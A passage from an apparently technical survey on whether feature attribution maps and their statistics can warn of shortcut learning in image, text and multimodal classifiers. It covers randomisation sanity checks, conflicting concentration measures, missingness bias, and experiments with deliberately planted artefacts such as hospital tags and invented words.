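Human judgement can replace the environments. For the coloured digits, a person who knows that ink colour doesn't matter can choose between the two worlds, which no amount of pooled data could distinguish. An attribution statistic can save labour by ranking the maps, so that the person looks first at the most suspicious ones and judges whether the highlighted regions ought to matter. Since a complete and linear method can give zero attribution to a feature that affects the output, or a large attribution to one that has no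 effect near that input, the person should edit the suspected region to confirm that the model relies on it before acting on the map.

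## Randomisation tests and disagreements between attribution measures

An attribution statistic can warn of shortcut learning only if it depends on what the model has learned. Some attribution methods produce nearly the same map even after a trained network's weights are replaced with random numbers, so statistics computed from those maps mostly describe the input image rather than the model.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

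Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained network's last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on down to the input, comparing the attribution map with the original at each stage. An attribution method fails if its maps hardly change although the network has lost everything it learned. They randomised their largest network, an image classifier called Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps.

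For the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them until it classified more than 95% of the training images correctly. The network can only memorise such labels, so it does no better than guessing on test images. If its maps look like those of a normally trained network, the attribution method doesn't reflect the relation between images and labels. The shuffled-label network is also an extreme case of what a label-free warning should catch, because its high training accuracy doesn't carry over to new images.

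Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of input gradients that sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the input. Both it and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the weight test, because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

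The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. With signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map on Inception v3 fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same. But when Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values first, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in their example remained visible after many layers had been randomised. They put this down to the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which carries the structure of the input into the map regardless of the weights.

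Entropy and the Gini index also have this problem because they use absolute values. Both partly measure how many pixels the digit covers. For example, a handwritten digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels might have 150 that are not black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients can give non-zero scores only to those 150, so the attribution entropy is at most 7.2 of a possible 9.6 bits and the Gini index is at least 0.81, whether the network is trained, untrained or trained on shuffled labels.

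### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test because of the images used. A digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network relies on it and an untrained network may respond to it too. If it does, a good attribution method should return similar maps for both networks. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the comparison.

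They therefore built tasks where they knew the right map and expected an untrained network to give a different one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the object relevant to each trained network's task, so it passes by this standard.

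The two digit networks classify the same kind of picture but rely on different objects in it. A developer worried about shortcuts has to tell apart networks that differ in much the same way. However, the evidence is a handful of example maps, and anyone reading them already knows which object should matter.

Randomising from the output downwards also leaves more of the network intact than it seems to, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, random or not. Strong signals also tend to survive. The paper proves that if one group of inputs to a neuron is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights make the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. Many networks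 also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, left its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes strongly correlated with the old ones. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, so a method that returns noise would do better on the check.

The same paper reports an occlusion experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images that favoured guided backpropagation, contrary to the randomisation test. Blurring the 30 regions with the highest attribution lowered the network's score much more when the regions came from guided backpropagation than when they came from plain or integrated gradients. The paper concludes that the randomisation test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

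### Testing the statistic itself

A map can pass the randomisation test while its statistics stay the same. Suppose that, in the earlier picture of 4 × 4 cells, the trained network's attribution is spread evenly over the four cells of the bird, and that after randomisation it is spread evenly over four cells of background. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1/3, so the map clearly passes the test. Both maps have an entropy of 2 bits and a Gini index of 0.75.

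The closest thing to a randomisation test of a statistic comes from Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They revised the weight test in two ways. One version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that a method can no longer do well just by being noisy. The other version drops the comparison of maps and measures how much their entropy rises when all weights become random:

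$$\text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ the map of the fully randomised network, and $\xi$ the histogram entropy. To compute $\xi$, sort the attribution values into bins and take the Shannon entropy of the share of cells in each bin. This measures how varied the values are, while attribution entropy measures how widely they spread over the picture. A perfectly even map has the highest possible attribution entropy and a histogram entropy of zero. In the 4 × 4 picture, a model that relies on the bird and one that relies on everything except the bird both have a histogram entropy of 0.81 bits, although their attribution entropies are 2 and 3.58 bits.

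Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on two ImageNet networks and two small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. No method ranked first in every setting, and the ranking differed considerably from that of the original test. For example, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients. They also included a fake method that returns random maps. The entropy of these maps can't depend on the model, so the method's expected score is zero. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but in some settings it scored slightly below the fake method, which means that the entropy of its maps barely rose when the network's trained weights were all randomised.

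Before using a statistic as an alarm, a developer could therefore run both tests on it. They would compute the statistic on the same unlabelled inputs for several normally trained networks, several with random weights and several trained on shuffled labels. If the values overlap, no threshold separates a sound model from one that has learned nothing useful. The tests need only training labels and computing time. Passing them would be weak evidence that the statistic detects shortcuts, though, because a network that has learned a shortcut also differs from a random one.

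### Concentration measures that rank maps differently

Even if a statistic depends on the weights, its value also depends on how the developer defines concentration and which attribution method produces the map. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared five measures across six attribution methods and six image networks. Two measures were the file size of the map after JPEG compression and the distortion caused by that compression. The others were attribution entropy (divided by its maximum), histogram entropy and the Gini index.

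Four of the attribution methods are integrated gradients and variants of it. Blur integrated gradients start from a blurred picture, guided integrated gradients choose a path that avoids steep gradients, and a method called IDGI weights each pixel by its squared gradient. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input. The sixth, Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, divides each change in the model's score along the path among the pixels with the weights

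$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. A high temperature $\tau$ spreads the weights evenly, and a low one concentrates them on the steepest pixels. These are the results for the network ResNet101, together with the overlap between the highlighted region and the outline of the object, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Attribution method | Attribution entropy (share of maximum) | Histogram entropy (bits) | Gini index | Overlap with object |
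|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.998 | 5.94 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.998 | 5.67 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.998 | 4.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.997 | 6.68 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| IDGI | 0.891 | 4.53 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| ERIG | 0.875 | 4.23 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

ERIG has the most concentrated maps by both entropies, but only the third most concentrated by the Gini index. Guided integrated gradients rank second by the Gini index and last by attribution entropy. The two entropies put the top four rows in exactly opposite orders when attribution entropy is given to four decimal places.

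Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the maps were prepared. Myana and colleagues computed the entropies from a greyscale picture of each map, with values from 0 to 255, and the Gini index from a different rendering. Scores with an entropy of 99.8% of the maximum can't have a Gini index much above 0.2, so the 0.80 in the table must have been computed from quite different scores. One possible reason is that converting signed scores to grey levels turns a pixel with zero attribution medium grey, so it counts as a sizeable share of the total. A developer who writes only "entropy of the attribution map" in a monitoring plan hasn't specified how to prepare the map.

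The choice of attribution method can also reverse a comparison between models. With integrated gradients, attribution maps are more concentrated for ResNet101 (Gini index 0.70) than for the image transformer EVA-02 (0.65). IDGI gives the opposite order, with 0.83 for ResNet101 and 0.89 for EVA-02. Four of the six methods give the higher index to ResNet101 and two to EVA-02. An alarm for unusually concentrated attribution could flag either network, depending on the method.

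Myana and colleagues also explain why a concentrated map can still be noisy. Irregular gradients put small scores all over a picture, including places irrelevant to the prediction. Removing these scores leaves the attribution on fewer pixels and lowers the entropy, but a map also becomes concentrated if a few noisy pixels get enormous scores. They think ERIG's maps are concentrated because it removes noise, since they overlap best with the object on all six networks. IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of the six networks but the worst overlap on all of them, because its squared gradients let isolated spikes through. The concentration measures ignore position, so Myana and colleagues needed hand-drawn outlines of the objects to distinguish the two cases.

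### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

Methods that mask parts of the input have a further source of error, known as missingness bias. The model was not trained on photographs with black squares or sentences full of placeholder words, so its output may change because the input is strange and not because evidence is missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels as having a tumour. When patches away from the tumour are blacked out, the classifier labels the brain healthy, although the tumour is still visible.

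They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{complete}}(c)} .$$

If a classifier reports a tumour in half of the complete scans and in a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.53 bits. The measure can be calculated without labels, but it also counts reasonable changes as bias, such as predicting the more common diagnosis when the masks cover most of the scan.

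The bias can raise attribution entropy even if the model relies only on the right feature. Suppose a scan has 16 patches and only the one containing the tumour matters. Hiding the tumour lowers the tumour score by 0.40, and the black square used as a mask lowers it by another 0.02 wherever it is placed. Occlusion then assigns 0.42 to the tumour patch and 0.02 to each of the other fifteen. The map's entropy is 2.6 bits instead of the 0 it would have without the bias, which might set off an alarm for diffuse attribution.

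Earlier remedies retrained the model on masked inputs, changed its architecture or filled the gaps with realistic content. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add one linear layer to its output. If $z$ is the vector of class scores, the corrected scores are $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the complete input, so this method also needs no labels. With two classes, the layer has only six parameters, and because the problem is convex, ordinary training finds the best solution. Fitting a separate correction for each proportion of masked patches reduced the bias further.

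On brain scans, the correction improved the maps from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs. The features ranked highest by the corrected maps, when kept alone, better preserved the model's prediction. But the training target stays "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour and the score should fall. The correction may therefore remove some real effects along with the bias, including the effect of masking a shortcut.

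### Small changes to the input

Attribution maps can also vary when neither the model nor its prediction does. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, show two maps that LIME produced for the same photograph in separate runs. The maps differ because LIME chooses its masks at random. Gradient methods return the same map for the same photograph every time, but a small change to the photograph can change the map a great deal. Someone can also deliberately alter attributions without changing a model's predictions.

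Measures of this instability also disagree. Myana and colleagues added small random changes to 100 ImageNet photographs, 50 times each, and recorded the largest change in the map. On ResNet101 it was 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.000086 for ERIG. A map with small scores can only change by small amounts, so they also divided the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input. The largest ratios were 30 for integrated gradients, 102 for SmoothGrad and 1.1 for ERIG. SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as integrated gradients when measured by absolute change, but less than a third as stable when measured by relative change. ERIG is more stable than integrated gradients on both measures, by a factor of about 8,000 on the first and 28 on the second.

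Stability does not show that a map reflects the model either. Myana and colleagues found that raising the temperature $\tau$ made ERIG maps more stable, but that the maps identified the important pixels less well once $\tau$ exceeded about 3. At extremely high temperatures, every pixel gets the same score for any network and any photograph, so the map hardly changes when the input does.

A developer can at least estimate how uncertain a statistic is. Gan and colleagues make several copies of the input with random noise added, compute a map for each copy, and derive a confidence interval for each pixel's median score. Each score has an even chance of lying above the median, so the number of scores above it follows a binomial distribution, however the scores themselves are distributed. With ten copies, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the median with 98%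 probability. The same calculation gives an interval for the median entropy or Gini index of the ten maps. If the intervals for two models overlap widely, the difference between their statistics may be due to noise alone.

### Random baselines for language models

For language models, researchers often replace words or pixels with internal features as the units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such features. It learns to approximate the activations $x$ of one layer of the language model as

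$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j ,$$

where each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature and almost all the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any given word. Another language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it. The description gets a high score if it predicts which other texts activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and either took the weights from before training or redrew the trained weights at random with the same mean and variance. In the larger models, the description scores for trained and random networks were nearly the same. Only a control that gave each word a new random code at each occurrence scored at chance. A random network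 passes on enough of its input for an autoencoder to find features that are easy to describe, such as one that responds to the word "Tuesday".

Heap and colleagues did find one statistic that separated trained models from random ones: the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens (words or pieces of words). This entropy is low for a feature that responds to a single token. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, which fits with later layers representing more abstract things. It tended to stay lower in random models and was high throughout in the control, so an alarm with a single threshold would miss one kind of bad model, as in the 4 × 4 picture. They call the analysis preliminary, and it measures when features are active, not how much they contribute to an output.

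In a 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed either the feature directions or the patterns that activate the features at random values, or kept the directions close to their random starting values, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for feature descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a given concept with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing specific facts. In a separate test with 3,200 known artificial features, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

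Random features fail some tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used a fully random autoencoder as its baseline. Changing the strength of that autoencoder's features altered the language model's output in ways that descriptions could not capture, even in late layers, where the effects of trained features became easier to explain. Korznikov and colleagues fixed only part of each autoencoder and let the rest learn, which may be why their autoencoders did so well at editing.

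## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers test whether attribution maps reveal a shortcut by planting one in the training data. They add an artefact, such as a hospital tag, to the images of one class and train a network on the whole data set. Once they have confirmed that the network relies on the artefact, they examine the maps.

The confirmation is necessary because a network may ignore some of the artefacts in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, treats the two questions separately. An attribute $A$ with value $a$ is a data artefact if it changes the probability of some label $y$,

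$$P_{\text{train}}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y=y),$$

but the trained classifier may exploit only some of these attributes. If the network ignores an artefact, a map that doesn't highlight it is correct.

Researchers can also vary the strength of the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, using one colour per class, and trains a classifier at each rate. It then checks whether the average attribution to real concepts in the images falls along with the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Measuring that accuracy requires labelled images without the shortcut.

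### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it skies and forests without any animals, it predicted the matching animal 97% of the time. The network could therefore classify images from the background alone, although it may also have used the animals when they were present.

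The researchers compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all attribution on the background behind the animal. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second ideal map, which weights the background by the attribution it gets when no animal is present. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored highest against the second map but only 0.075 against the first. So even when researchers know where the shortcut is, the result depends on how evenly they expect the attribution to cover it.

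They also tested whether people could use the maps. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. One of the models had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. These were the mean ratings:

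| Attribution method | Normal model | Model trained on planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradients and SmoothGrad, participants trusted the shortcut model less than the normal model, but some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher than the normal model. For each of the three methods, most participants said the shortcut model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. So they had noticed the problem but weren't sure it was a reason to reject the model. They rejected a model trained on random labels much more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. The shortcut model probably made few wrong predictions, since the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs.

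### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In the bird and dog experiment, every picture contained the shortcut. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the person inspecting the model doesn't know what the shortcut is and may have no pictures that contain it. The paper's example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

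They planted three artefacts, one at a time: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur applied to the background. Each marked a single class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To confirm reliance on an artefact that marks class $j$, they took images that the model didn't assign to $j$, added the artefact, and measured how often the prediction changed to $j$:

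$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction for } x^{+} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \neq j\big),$$

where $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ with the artefact added. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. The score doesn't use the correct labels, but it can only test an artefact that someone has thought of.

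They then compared maps using four measures. Let $E_{s}$ and $E_{n}$ be the maps of a spurious and a normal model, $g$ a map that highlights only the artefact, and $S$ the SSIM similarity of two maps.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | $S(E_s(x^+), g)$ | The map shows the artefact that the model uses |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_s(x), E_n(x))$ | Without the artefact in the image, the spurious model looks normal |
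| False alarm | $S(E_n(x^+), E_s(x^+))$ | With the artefact in the image, the normal model looks spurious |
| False alarm against ground truth | $S(E_n(x^+), g)$ | The map shows an artefact that the model doesn't use |

Despite its name, a high value of the cause-for-concern measure means that the maps would not alert anyone. Adebayo and colleagues read an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

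| Measure and artefact | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-signal detection, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
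| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm against ground truth, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A person who knows about the tag can find it in the maps, and the results for the stripes were similar. Blur is much harder to find. Over the three tasks, known-signal detection for blur was between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps were of little use even to someone who knew what to look for. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, which conflicts with these figures; the paper's conclusions follow the low ones.)

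A map can't highlight an artefact that is missing from the inspected image. In an example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained on images with a planted patch misclassified a test image without the patch. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the cause because it only scores parts of the test image. In such cases, a person can detect the shortcut only if the map of an ordinary image looks odd, which the cause-for-concern measure is meant to capture. For guided backpropagation, the two models' maps were fairly similar, so there was little to notice.

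The results for the other three methods are harder to interpret. Their cause-for-concern scores were between 0.22 and 0.42 on all tasks, which means the maps of spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. One reason to agree is that two normal networks trained from different random seeds may also produce different maps, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the shortcut caused a low score. Another is that the engineer in their example has no normal model to compare with the one being checked.

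False alarms are a further problem for any warning based on these maps. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to pictures of dogs, the gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to a map that highlights only the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. A statistic such as the share of attribution on the tag might therefore flag sound models about as often as defective ones. The spurious score, which measures whether adding the tag changes the prediction, separates the two kinds of model without using maps.

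A user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, supported these results. Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on spurious signals, and the others didn't. Besides SmoothGrad, the study covered influential training images (those that most affected a prediction) and a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. These were the median ratings of a model with a shortcut, again from 1 to 5:

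| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The maps lowered participants' confidence by one point but didn't lead them to reject the model. Only participants who were warned and given TCAV scores rejected it, and TCAV can reveal a shortcut only if someone includes it among the concepts to test. For X-rays, the scores of the ordinary clinical concepts did not differ significantly between normal and spurious models.

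### Training a classifier to read the maps

People may overlook information that the maps do contain. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the person with a classifier. The paper also objected to SSIM as a measure. It compared ideal heatmaps, which highlight exactly what each model uses, with heatmaps of pure noise. Known-signal detection was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern scores were 0.991 and 0.996, so the measures barely separated the two in this setting. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM of almost zero between random images, so the scale presumably depends on how the maps are prepared.

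For each artefact, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks on data with the artefact planted in one class and 100 on clean data. They took 70 networks of each kind, computed explanations for many images, and trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so 0.5 is guessing. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds and a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

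$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}},$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this, which is why they report accuracy instead.

The tasks were to recognise simple shapes in two datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered scenes). The integrated gradients scores below include a separate figure for unaffected images, which have no artefact and don't belong to the class the artefact marks.

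| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The scores for unaffected images are surprising. The ideal heatmaps scored only 0.49 on them, since both kinds of network should rely on the shape alone. Real heatmaps still revealed which networks had learned the shortcut, even though, according to Cardozo and colleagues, they show nothing obvious to a human observer. Learning a shortcut evidently changes how a network processes even the images that the shortcut doesn't affect.

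This result is evidence against the claim that the maps contain no usable information about an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't provide a label-free warning. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew to be spurious or clean, and they trained a new classifier for each artefact. They didn't test whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on stripes. The classifier may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images instead of reliance on the shortcut. A developer who could train 70 clean networks would already have data without the shortcut, and could use one of those networks.

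Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, need only three networks: the one under test, a baseline trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as gender. They divide each picture into regions, rank the regions by their average attribution, and take each region's median rank over all test images. This gives every network one profile $R$. They remove from the first and third profiles whatever a linear regression on the baseline's profile can predict, and correlate the remainders:

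$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(R_{\text{test}} - \hat R_{\text{test}},\; R_{\text{attribute}} - \hat R_{\text{attribute}}\big).$$

A high value means that the tested network departs from the baseline in the same regions that are informative about gender.

In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, using 10,000 pictures of which all but 50 showed blond women or men with other hair colours. The correlation was 0.96. It fell as they added exceptions, and was negative by the time these made up 40% of the training set. On chest X-rays, with sex as the shortcut, it fell from 0.91 towards zero. A common alternative, testing whether gender can be read from a network's internal activations, didn't distinguish the biased CelebA network (AUROC 0.98) from the baseline (0.97). The correlation is therefore a much better indicator that a network relies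 on gender than the presence of gender information in its activations. But it requires aligned images, a suspected attribute, and labels for both the attribute and the task. With those labels a developer can compute worst-group accuracy directly, as they also did, so the main gain is knowing where in the picture the shortcut lies.

### Shortcut words in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments that people had rated for toxicity. In the simplest version, one word determines the label. In another, the word determines the label only if a second planted word is in the same text. In the last, the order of two words determines the label, and neither word alone predicts it. The researchers added enough texts with a working shortcut to make the training set 20% larger.

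To check whether the networks relied on the shortcut, they tested them on texts that all contained it, with labels that followed it. The networks were at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Planting the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points, too little for a developer to notice.

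For a shortcut of $k$ words, precision is the fraction of the $k$ words with the highest attribution that belong to the shortcut. The table gives precision on short film reviews for BERT, a pretrained transformer, and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Attribution method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
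| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder words as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but score them differently. A network represents each word as a vector, so the gradient for a word is also a vector and must be reduced to a single score. For BERT, the gradient's length identifies the planted word almost every time, but the mean of its entries misses it more than half the time because positive and negative values cancel. Gradient times input is nearly perfect for the LSTM and fails for BERT. These figures come from one training run per setting, but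 the differences are large.

If an attribution method doesn't rank the shortcut word near the top, any statistic computed from its scores can mislead. A high top-1 share, for example, would measure concentration on some other word. The best method for one network may not work for another, and Bastings and colleagues could identify it only because they knew the planted words. A developer could follow their procedure to choose a method before searching for real shortcuts, but would still have to recognise a shortcut on seeing it, which is easier for an invented word than for, say, an actor's name. In one ordinary film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of all words, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score.

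### A marker in a few of the inputs

The experiment closest to a label-free warning uses classifiers that take both an image and a text. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much a prediction depends on the image and how much on the text, and flag inputs where the balance is unusual. They call the method counterfactual modality attribution.

The first step is to edit the image and the text until the predicted class changes. Generative models propose realistic edits, and the classifier's own scores guide the search. Let $v$ be the log-odds of the original prediction. The method computes $v$ for the original input, for the edited input, and for the two mixtures of an original and an edited part. The contributions of the image, the text and their interaction are

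$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\emptyset), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\emptyset), \qquad \Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\emptyset),$$

where $v(I)$ is the score with the original image and the edited text, $v(T)$ is the reverse, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the score with both edited. The image's share of the attribution is $|\Phi_I|$ divided by the sum of the three absolute values.

Hasić and colleagues planted a small marker in the corner of 2% of a set of digit images to indicate the digit 0. In another 2% of the inputs, a line in the accompanying text gave away the label. They also planted a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-rays with written reports to indicate an abnormal scan. For the tests, they kept only the shortcut cases in which the classifier followed the marker or the line against the other evidence. The digit marker raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to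 74.9%, and the text line raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. On the X-rays, the marker raised the image's share from 18.8% to 77.7%.

To turn this into an alarm, they compare the three contributions with those of a reference set of 200 digit inputs or 100 X-ray cases. After standardising the contributions, they measure the distance from an input to its 25th nearest neighbour in the reference set, then rank this distance among the corresponding distances within the set. With $n$ reference inputs,

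$$\alpha(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference inputs at least as unusual as } x}{n+1}.$$

The method flags an input if $\alpha(x)$ is at or below a chosen threshold.

| Inputs | Flagged at 0.05 | Flagged at 0.10 | Flagged at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, image marker | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text line | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
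| X-rays, image marker | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.10, the method caught every image shortcut and about three quarters of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But the samples were very small. Each group started with 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray cases, and the researchers then removed those in which the classifier didn't follow the shortcut. The percentages imply that 12 inputs with the digit marker and 14 with the text line remained, each explained three times with different random seeds.

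The lack of false alarms may also be luck. A threshold of 0.10 flags roughly a tenth of all inputs that resemble the reference set, and only 4% of the reference inputs contain a shortcut. Even if the method flags all of these, it should also flag about 6% of the clean inputs. At that rate, a sample of 15 clean inputs would produce no false alarms about 40% of the time.

The reference set includes four examples of each type of shortcut. This is realistic, because a random draw from the training data would contain about as many, and nobody would have to label them. But it also means that the experiment tests a rare shortcut. With only four marked inputs in the reference set, the 25th nearest neighbour of an input with the marker must be one without it, which is far away. If 25 of the 200 reference inputs had the marker, the 25th neighbour could be another marked input close by, and the method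 might not flag the input. The limit for contaminated reference sets also applies here. If half of the reference inputs had the marker, a threshold of 0.10 could flag at most about a fifth of marked inputs. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may look typical and that legitimate inputs may look unusual.

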